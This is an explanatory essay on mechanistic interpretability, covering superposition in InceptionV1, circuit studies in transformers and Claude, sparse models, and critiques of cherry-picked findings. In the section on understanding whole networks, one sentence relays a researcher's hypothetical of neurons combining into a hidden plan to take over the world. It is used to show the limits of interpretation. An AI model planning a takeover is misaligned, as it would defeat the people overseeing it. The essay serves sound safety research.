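One of the Circuits group's own case studies exposed an obstacle to its program. A neuron in mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the picture and wheels at the bottom. This looks like another success, with a much more complex object than a curve.

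Olah and colleagues then followed the neuron's connections into the next layer and found no pure car detector there. The network had spread the car feature over a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. It had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed the feature with others, which suggests that the mixing was not an unavoidable side effect of how it recognizes cars and dogs. The group suggested that this kind of superposition saves neurons.

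Two neurons can represent three features. Suppose that a poodle activates only the first neuron, a terrier activates only the second, and a car activates both. A later neuron can detect cars by firing only when both are active, as long as a poodle and a terrier do not appear together. Larger layers have far more room for such arrangements. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

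The saving is a serious problem for anyone tracing circuits. A strong weight from one of the dog detectors to a later neuron might concern dogs, cars or both. If each neuron has five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between the meanings of two neurons, and 125 possible paths through a chain of three. The group mostly avoided this difficulty when studying the curve detectors, so their explanation of those neurons is poor evidence about parts of the network where neurons have several meanings.

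The group openly acknowledged the problem of polysemantic neurons, which mix several features. It hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks that do not mix them. Olah also asked in a tutorial whether some features stay hidden because they are only ever small parts of many neurons. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find such features, even among the curve detectors, and described polysemantic neurons as a "significant barrier" to the original project.

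In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had co-written the essay and was by then at the AI company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition. His best-known example was a neuron that fires for both cat faces and car fronts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 his project could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, but he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is about 90 percent, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

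These figures are evidence about whether people can understand most of a network, a question the curve detectors could not settle. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that Cammarata's definition was too loose and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), noted that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. A shared outline also explains why one neuron fires for cats and cars better than it explains why the network spreads a car feature over several dog detectors.

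### From circuits to a whole network

Even a network in which every neuron had one clear meaning might be hard to understand as a whole. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron's role can depend on which other neurons fire with it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects combines with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world, which a list of what each neuron means on its own would not reveal.

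Olah and colleagues cautiously hoped that, with enough effort, "statements about model behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits". This assumes that the parts of a network determine the whole in a way people can follow. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls this compositionality, and defines it as the ability to derive the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts and the way they fit together. Researchers already know every weight in a network and still find its behavior opaque, so the parts have to be of the right kind. The paper argues that choosing them requires a formal theory of what the parts are, how they combine and what they mean. The curve study gave a convincing account of one part without such a theory.

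The parts also have to be reasonably separate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two tests for this in language models. A circuit should be consistent, so that mostly the same units recur across examples of a task. It should also be specific, so that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. If the same units appear whatever the task, explaining one circuit does not isolate a piece that researchers can combine with others.

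Small gaps in each explanation matter more when researchers combine many explanations. If the explanation of each layer captured 95 percent of what the layer contributes, and the errors compounded, the combined explanation of ten layers would capture 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Real errors might partly cancel out, but researchers can't assume so in advance. The unexplained small weights are therefore a minor flaw in an existence proof for one circuit, but could be a major one in an account of a whole network.

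Attempts to combine circuits are at an early stage. *CircuitTree* (2026) notes that earlier work combined only two or a handful of circuits, and counted a combination as a success if it still performed the separate tasks. The paper's own project combines circuits for single speech sounds, taken from a speech-recognition network, to recognize syllables. Researchers obtain these circuits by pruning away everything a task does not need. A working combination would therefore be evidence that circuits fit together, but it could work without anyone understanding them.

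When Olah posed the challenge of understanding all of InceptionV1, he admitted that it was unclear how to formalize the goal. He suggested that researchers could make larger networks manageable by understanding circuits in a hierarchy, and by studying how networks differ instead of starting from scratch on each one. He has since become more guarded. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes him as saying that a large fraction of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse engineering for more limited problems that it can test on current models.

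The skeptic who brought up the toad said that a method would be persuasive if the effort it required grew more slowly than the range of behavior it explained. The curve detector research could not show this, because it was a single, very laborious case. At three months per family of ten neurons, one team would need 250 years to study the 1,000 such families that would make up InceptionV1.

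## Have larger or harder circuits been understood as well?

Researchers have since understood some circuits that are larger than the curve detectors or whose workings are harder to guess, mostly in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. This is to be expected if the curve detectors proved that people can understand a circuit a network learned by itself. The most nearly complete accounts are of tiny networks or very simple tasks. In large models, researchers can sometimes follow the main steps of a computation, but most of it remains unexplained.

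### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network saw 30 percent of them in training and learned to answer nearly all the others. The researchers claimed to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm it had learned, which turns addition into rotation around a circle:

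1. The network converts each input number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The whole number k, called a frequency, sets how far around the circle each step of one goes.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs into those of their sum, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 for the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and is smaller for every other answer.
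4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and favors the answer with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the scores across frequencies rules it out.

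A sum of such cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3 percent and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else cut the error by 70 percent.

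The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and 5 percent of the variance remains unexplained. Most of this remainder seems to be noise for the task, since the network did better without it. It is therefore fair to claim full understanding of the algorithm, but not of every number the network produces.

This result goes beyond the curve detectors in two respects. It covers a whole network from input to output, and few programmers would have thought of adding numbers by trigonometry. The second point partly answers Casper's complaint that researchers study tasks whose solutions they can guess. Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues trace how it formed during training. The network memorized its examples first and began to answer new questions only much later, quite suddenly. The researchers measured how well the five frequencies performed on their own and found that the rotation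 method had formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement.

But the network was a toy with one task and one circuit, and analyzing it still took a lot of manual work. The explanation also does not cover every network that learns the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes findings by Zhong and colleagues that some networks learn a "pizza" method instead of the "clock" method of rotation, and that one network can run several methods in parallel.

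### Two explanations of the same behavior

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of actions, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, in which doing one action and then another always amounts to some action in the set. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues built on the addition result by training small networks on other groups. They concluded that a network represents each action as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and picks the action that best matches the product. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network instead uses cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of actions that share a property, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

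Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, open their case for auditing the field with this dispute. Both studies had passed peer review and looked credible, yet they contradicted each other about the mechanism. In 2025, Wu and colleagues placed both in one framework. Each study was partly right, but their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

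The setting was very favorable to the researchers because the networks were tiny and the task had an exact mathematical description. If two careful teams can disagree about such networks, an explanation that fits the evidence in a larger network may also have an alternative that no one has found. Lan and colleagues cite work arguing that several circuits can match the same behavior equally well. A good fit therefore does not justify calling a circuit fully understood unless researchers have also compared the explanation with serious alternatives.

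### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed account of a circuit for a natural-language task in a real language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word's position to another's. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

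The researchers explained the behavior with 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to steer another set of heads away from "John", and that set copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers found the heads by working backward from the answer. They replaced the signal along one path with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

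The 26 heads still produced 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. But a circuit with fewer heads matched the model about as well, even though it could easily be shown to be missing parts, so a close match in performance is poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

One reason is that the model has backup heads. When the researchers disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, the backups took over and the preference fell by only 5 percent. The researchers therefore added a stricter test. Let F(M) be the model's preference for the right name and F(C) the circuit's. If the circuit is complete, removing the same set of heads K from both should have about the same effect, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. It was small for sets chosen at random. But a search for the worst sets found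 some that made the circuit and the model behave very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the undamaged model's preference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues listed what they did not understand. They could not explain what determines where the heads that suppress "John" get their information. They left out the model's layers of ordinary neurons, although the model could not do the task when every such layer except the first was disabled. Their averaging method also preserved information common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next, so their account explains how the model chooses between two names but not how it comes to produce a name.

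The explanation did suggest a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With that sentence added, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit. The task is still a common test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the model's mistakes, on a set of prompts that GPT-2 Small got right about 80 percent of the time.

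In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned demands like these into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. They tested whether each circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. Lan and colleagues write the last condition as F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every part k of the circuit C, where F measures the mismatch between C and the model M. This means that removing any part should make the match worse.

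Synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into networks, met the ideal criteria, so the tests are not impossibly strict. Circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. These may have fallen short because the researchers missed some parts, or because trained networks do not confine a behavior to one neat set of parts. Either would make "fully understood" too strong a description of these circuits.

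### Tracing the steps in Claude

Language models had become far larger by March 2025. That month, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presented case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model's neurons often seemed to mix unrelated meanings, so instead of tracing them directly, the researchers trained a replacement, made of 30 million features, to imitate the neurons' output. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the final answer. They removed the less important connections and grouped related features by hand.

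Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it might have memorized. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer, although a more direct path also operated. The researchers tested this account by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate step about the state affects the answer.

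Another study examined how Claude completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and settle on a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because Claude does not always plan or because their method missed some features.

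Both behaviors are much harder than detecting a curve, and the planning was a surprise, but the accounts of them are much less complete. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", by which they mean concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts. This is a weaker claim than defenders make for the curve detectors. The Dallas study shows that a two-step mechanism exists in Claude, but not that anyone has fully understood the circuit that contains it.

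The researchers estimated that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Part of the loss occurs because the replacement does not imitate Claude perfectly, and the graphs mark the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also copies Claude's attention patterns unchanged, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another without explaining why. Trimming and grouping the graph loses more detail. In a shorter summary of the work, Anthropic added that some of the mechanisms might be artifacts of the tools.

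Lindsey and colleagues described "massive complexity" as their most consistent finding, even for responses in relatively simple contexts. Almost every prompt involved several mechanisms running in parallel, some cooperating and some competing. They thought a faithful description would require an overwhelmingly large graph, and their account of a mechanism nearly always left something out.

The method is at least much faster than the original circuits work, in which studying the curve detectors took months. Once trained researchers had a graph, they could usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it could take longer. But each graph covers only one prompt, so analyzing single prompts faster does not explain the model as a whole.

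More recent work has started to automate the remaining manual work. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found a very similar two-step circuit for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In both models, people had interpreted the graphs by hand. ADAG groups the features and writes the descriptions automatically, and its developers ran it on a whole set of questions about capitals. This should make it easier to see whether a mechanism recurs across many prompts, though automation does not by itself recover what the graphs leave out.

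### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

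The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task well with the rest of the model held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

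They then explained circuits for three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took roughly a day. The simplest circuit closes a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers' diagram shows all of the circuit's 12 nodes and 9 connections.

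By that standard, it is a more complete account than that of the curve detectors, whose many small weights nobody explained. But the circuit is also far smaller than the curve circuit, which had around 50,000 parameters and worked on photographs. The account also covers only this task. Some of the nodes respond to other things elsewhere in Python code, and the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that link its main components to the rest of the model.

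The circuit for closing nested lists gave a better test of understanding, because it led to predictions the researchers could check. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. With made-up numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens (the units of text the model reads) give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

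The model did make the mistake on long lists, and the effect closely tracked the strength of the signal the researchers had identified. They also fooled the model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way. Few people would have predicted the long-list failure without the circuit, so it is better evidence of understanding than the repeated "Mary".

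Gao and colleagues became less confident as the tasks became harder. They were confident about the quotation marks, "reasonably confident" about the brackets, and only believed they had found the method for tracking a variable's type. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components left out of the short description add another 1,217. They thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples chosen for the task.

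Sparse models are also a special case. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers considered them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge. A circuit in a network that researchers have forced to be simple is an existence proof for that kind of network, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary networks than the curve detectors were, since nobody trained InceptionV1 to be interpretable.

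Gao and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that sparse circuits can reveal something about dense models, but the researchers also said that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

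### From chosen circuits to whole networks

Three hand-picked circuits cannot show how much of a sparse model is understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead examines single weights in Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so most of a sparse model's parameters may be individually understandable. However, one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so explaining each weight would not be enough to explain how the weights together produce a behavior.

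The boldest recent claim is about InceptionV1, the network the field began with. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports training a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The Circuits group had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but Cammarata judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. He called the new version "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand".

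Cammarata also withdrew the group's example of a car feature that appeared to spread over several dog neurons. He now thinks no later neuron uses that combination, so the network was not storing a hidden car feature there. If he is right, one of the main reasons to expect difficulty in the deeper layers was mistaken.

Of all the cases, this comes closest to meeting Olah's 2020 challenge to understand one whole network. But Olah named a different network, and Cammarata offers the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Labeling neurons is also less demanding than rebuilding them by hand, as the group did for the curve detectors. A hand-written replacement for a late layer of the improved network, tested on photographs, would make it much clearer what "mostly" means.

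Anthropic's interpretability team had the similarly ambitious aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of language models by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, toward research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months and toward descriptions of models at different levels of abstraction.

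Lindsey's reasons for the change of direction include the growing need to investigate misbehaving models now. That need would favor quicker methods even if a complete account were achievable in the long run, so the change does not by itself show whether full understanding is possible. Researchers can account for nearly everything that matters in a network that adds numbers, or in a 12-node circuit that closes quotation marks, but nobody has yet done so for a model like Claude.

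## Were the published circuits cherry-picked?

Researchers mostly chose to publish circuits they could explain, and the Circuits group did not hide this. Cherry-picking is a stronger objection to general claims about InceptionV1 than to the account of the curve detectors.

### What the critics objected to

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos warned that researchers who judge pictures by eye can pick examples that exaggerate some property, "intentionally or unintentionally". They compared this to a Rorschach test, in which people's descriptions of inkblots reveal more about the people than about the inkblots. Someone studying a neuron decides which images to look at, which to dismiss as noise and how broadly to word the label. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can make the neuron's behavior look simpler than it is.

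They also thought that showing something exists is usually a weak result, because it rarely shows whether the network depends on it. They preferred predictions that could fail. For example, if a network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, removing those neurons should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it the most.

Räuker and colleagues also worried that judging methods by their best cases could lead the field to favor methods that explain only simple parts of a network. They therefore asked researchers to test methods on deliberately difficult neurons as well as random ones, and to state plainly when a method works only in limited cases.

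In 2023, Casper charged that the Circuits results were cherry-picked. InceptionV1 contains a huge number of small subnetworks, and *Zoom In* presented a few of them as coherent circuits without correcting for the many others it could have presented. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If a meaningless subnetwork has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking meaningful, a researcher who can look through 10,000 meaningless subnetworks should expect ten of them to look meaningful.

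Casper also thought the published pictures were clearer than typical ones. The cover of *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah and others, showed patterns easy to describe, while random neurons from a deep layer of Inception-v4 produced much murkier images. Inception-v4 is a different network, which may account for part of the contrast. Readers could make a fairer comparison using the article's appendix, which showed every unit in nine layers of InceptionV1.

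Casper accepted that examples help readers build intuition and conceded that the curve work left little room for plausible doubt. But he objected that researchers too often offered one example after another instead of a systematic test.

### Ten successes out of how many?

If only 1 percent of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons are clear, a researcher who can browse them all still has 100 to choose from and will easily find ten to show. If 80 percent are clear, there are 8,000 to choose from, and the ten published neurons might look exactly the same. Only the length of the search would differ, since someone drawing neurons at random would need about 1,000 draws to find ten clear ones in the first case and about 13 in the second.

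A random sample can tell these situations apart. If 40 out of 50 randomly chosen neurons are clear, the usual 95 percent range for the true share p contains every value that satisfies

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/50),

which is roughly 67 to 89 percent. The calculation assumes that people have agreed on what counts as clear before they see the sample.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an analysis that split a weight matrix in a small language model into directions and scored how coherent the words associated with each direction were. Most directions were no more interpretable than those from a random matrix, but a minority scored much higher. An article that showed only that minority could describe each direction accurately and still mislead readers about how interpretable the matrix is overall.

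### Sorting every neuron in five layers

The Circuits group's most complete survey was its overview of early vision, which sorted all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The overview grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. Readers could click on any neuron to see the weights between it and the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layer before and the layer after. The group recommended this to anyone "concerned about cherry-picking".

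This was a serious reply, since it let readers examine neurons that the group had no reason to show off. But putting a neuron in a family is much easier than explaining it, especially when many of the families were defined for convenience and the group spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons.

The share of unclear neurons seems to depend heavily on the layer. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85 percent of the first layer's 64 filters fall into two simple groups, detectors for lines and for contrasting colors, which leaves about ten others. Mixed3b, the last of the five layers, has more than a dozen complex categories. The researchers found it frustrating that many neurons there could not be described simply in terms of lines or textures but were not yet specific to any object. Mixed3b is the hardest layer to sort, and it contains 480 of the 1,056 neurons in the overview,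 nearly half.

The group published its sorting of the neurons as downloadable files, so anyone can count those it left without a specific family. The number of unexplained neurons could be higher than that count, because a broad family such as "textures" can also contain neurons whose exact role nobody knows.

Automatic labeling keeps researchers from choosing their favorites, but the labels can be wrong. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an early method, Network Dissection, which compares every unit in a network with images in which people have marked a fixed set of concepts. When the Circuits group compared its own labels with this kind of labeling, one mixed3b neuron matched "cat" best, but the group thought it detected whiskers pointing left. Because a method can name only the concepts in its set, a full automatic count may still get many neurons wrong.

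The overview also leaves out about nine-tenths of the network. The group started with early vision partly because it was especially easy to study, so even a perfect account of these early layers would be a poor guide to the deeper ones.

### Many tests of the same neurons

Choosing a neuron because its pictures look clear does the most harm when those pictures are also used as the proof. The curve detectors also had to pass other tests, which were among the group's seven lines of evidence.

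Repeated testing can make up for a wide search. Suppose a neuron that has nothing to do with curves has a 10 percent chance of passing any one test. Among 10,000 such neurons, about 1,000 would pass a given test by luck. If the seven tests were independent, the expected number passing all of them would be 10,000 × 0.1⁷, or 0.001.

The seven tests overlap, however. A neuron whose weights form a curve will tend to produce a curve in a feature visualization, and the same small group designed and judged all seven tests. If the seven amounted to only three independent tests, about ten unrelated neurons would pass by chance. But we would not expect those ten to be rotated copies of one another, with weights that rotate to match.

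This reply therefore works well for the curve detectors, but not for every circuit in *Zoom In*. The claim that a car feature is spread over dog neurons, which Cammarata has since withdrawn, had much less evidence. Extra tests also cannot show how common such clear neurons are, because the group ran them on neurons it had already selected.

### When a pattern is too complex to be chance

Olah and Jermyn argued that some findings hold up even if they were cherry-picked, because they show what the pair called the "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that it cannot be noise, a measurement artifact or the product of some other source. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. They compared the idea to an informal version of statistical significance. A significance test checks a particular hypothesis stated in advance, whereas here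 researchers notice an unexpected pattern and ask whether anything uninteresting could have produced it.

One example is the grids of 25 weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. If every weight were positive or negative at random, a particular arrangement of signs would appear about once in 2²⁵, or 34 million, grids. If a researcher looked through a million grids and accepted any of 1,000 suggestive arrangements, such as arcs, lines and circles, about 30 would turn up by luck. One such grid would therefore be weak evidence, but the curve detectors have many, and the arcs in them rotate in step with the orientations of the neurons they connect. Random weights might be smoother than this calculation assumes, which would make simple shapes more common but would not make them rotate with the neurons' orientations.

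A real pattern can also come from something other than the network being studied. Olah and Jermyn gave the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Some of these maps look highly structured mainly because the original image does. Leavitt and Morcos had already described experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after the network's parameters were replaced with random ones. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, often produced very similar pictures.

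The curve weights are less vulnerable to this problem, because researchers read them directly from the network without using a photograph. Even so, Olah and Jermyn said only that something was clearly there, and accepted that people could argue over its interpretation. For example, nobody doubts that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds strongly to both, but people dispute what the response means.

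This argument is also in some tension with Leavitt and Morcos's advice that researchers should become more skeptical as a picture becomes more intuitively appealing. A striking pattern counts as evidence only if chance and other sources would rarely produce it, and a researcher's sense of wonder is a poor measure of that. Comparing the pattern with one from a random network is a better test. The difference should be large enough to see by eye for the curve detectors, but the signal of structure has no agreed threshold for subtler patterns.

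### What people can predict from the pictures

Researchers outside the group tested the pictures on people. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a feature map, which is one neuron's activations across all positions in a picture. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

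In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92 percent after seeing real photographs that activated the feature map. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts and laypeople did not differ significantly.

Borowski and colleagues also tested for cherry-picking by comparing feature maps that looked especially interpretable in the 2017 article's appendix with randomly selected ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked maps, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image. This counts against the suspicion that the pictures are useful only for a few selected feature maps. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, because it had only ten participants and their scores were already near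 the maximum.

The scores also overstate how often participants knew the answer, because some guesses are correct. If participants know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, their score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 92 percent therefore means they knew the answer 84 percent of the time, and a score of 82 percent means they knew it 64 percent of the time. Even "knowing" may mean only matching similar-looking images. Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

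Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on a much larger scale. They drew 84 units at random from each of nine vision models, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers. With photographs as references, people scored around 80 percent on all nine models, which by the guessing formula means they knew the answer about 60 percent of the time. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

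That result was for the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme photographs, starting with ones around the 99th percentile. Scores with photographic references dropped sharply, and scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance. Units that people found easy in the first version were not necessarily easy in the harder ones. InceptionV1 was not one of the two models, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any label based mainly on a neuron's strongest examples. For neuron 379, the Circuits group had looked at the whole range of activations.

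*Capability ≠ Interpretability* notes that studies of this kind have sampled only a small fraction of each model's features. But a random sample of about 80 can estimate an average share to within roughly ten percentage points, even if the model has many thousands of features. Small samples are a bigger problem for finding rare kinds of neuron or comparing layers.

These studies meet the demand for random neurons, but they tested only whether people can predict a neuron's response from pictures. They didn't ask participants to explain how earlier neurons produce that response, which is what a circuit diagram is supposed to explain.

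### When the pictures mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network whose feature visualizations were deliberately wrong. They took one unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They trained a third to distinguish photographs from synthetic images, and connected all three so that the circuit passed on the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for synthetic images. The resulting unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed a donut. They used the same method to rearrange the visualizations of the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

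Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original, unsabotaged InceptionV1. They took units in the last layer, each of which recognizes a known category, such as a kind of cat. For each earlier layer, they compared the activity produced by a unit's feature visualization with the activity produced by photographs from the same category. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualization's activity was about as dissimilar to that of the photographs as the activity from unrelated categories was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

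They also proved a general limit on how well a neuron's activations can be predicted from its extremes. Suppose someone knows only the neuron's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and which inputs produce them. Predicting the midpoint for every other input guarantees an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. Without strong additional knowledge about the neuron, no other method can guarantee a smaller error, because many functions share the same two extremes and differ everywhere else.

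Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommended using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis. They also advised combining them with other methods, as Olah and colleagues had. The account of the curve detectors mostly meets this standard because it relies on more than feature visualization, but labels based on a quick look at a visualization do not meet it.

Real examples can be misleading too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in the language model BERT were about the meanings of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described events on particular dates. In novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with sentences from only one of these sources could have settled on a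 simple and wrong label.

The researchers then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random combinations of neurons and 29 random sets of sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or top examples. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons and 82 percent of the random combinations, but for only 14 percent of the random sentence sets. Across the collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

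This is partly because BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. The sentences that score highest in any direction are therefore likely to have something in common, even if the direction has no special role in the network. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples therefore does not by itself show that the neuron has a meaning.

BERT's last layer is very different from early vision, so the 82 percent figure does not carry over to InceptionV1, but interpretations of InceptionV1's neurons still need to be tested on a second dataset. The curve detectors passed a test of this kind when they responded to simple drawings after the group had studied them on photographs. The neurons that the group studied for only a few minutes had much less protection against the same illusion.

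### Comparisons with random networks

Since 2025, researchers have found that sparse autoencoders need similar checks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports training them on language models with random parameters. The resulting features scored close to those from fully trained models on automatic interpretability tests. This may be because the text already has structure, which a random network largely preserves. As with saliency maps, the features may be easy to describe because of the data rather than anything the network learned.

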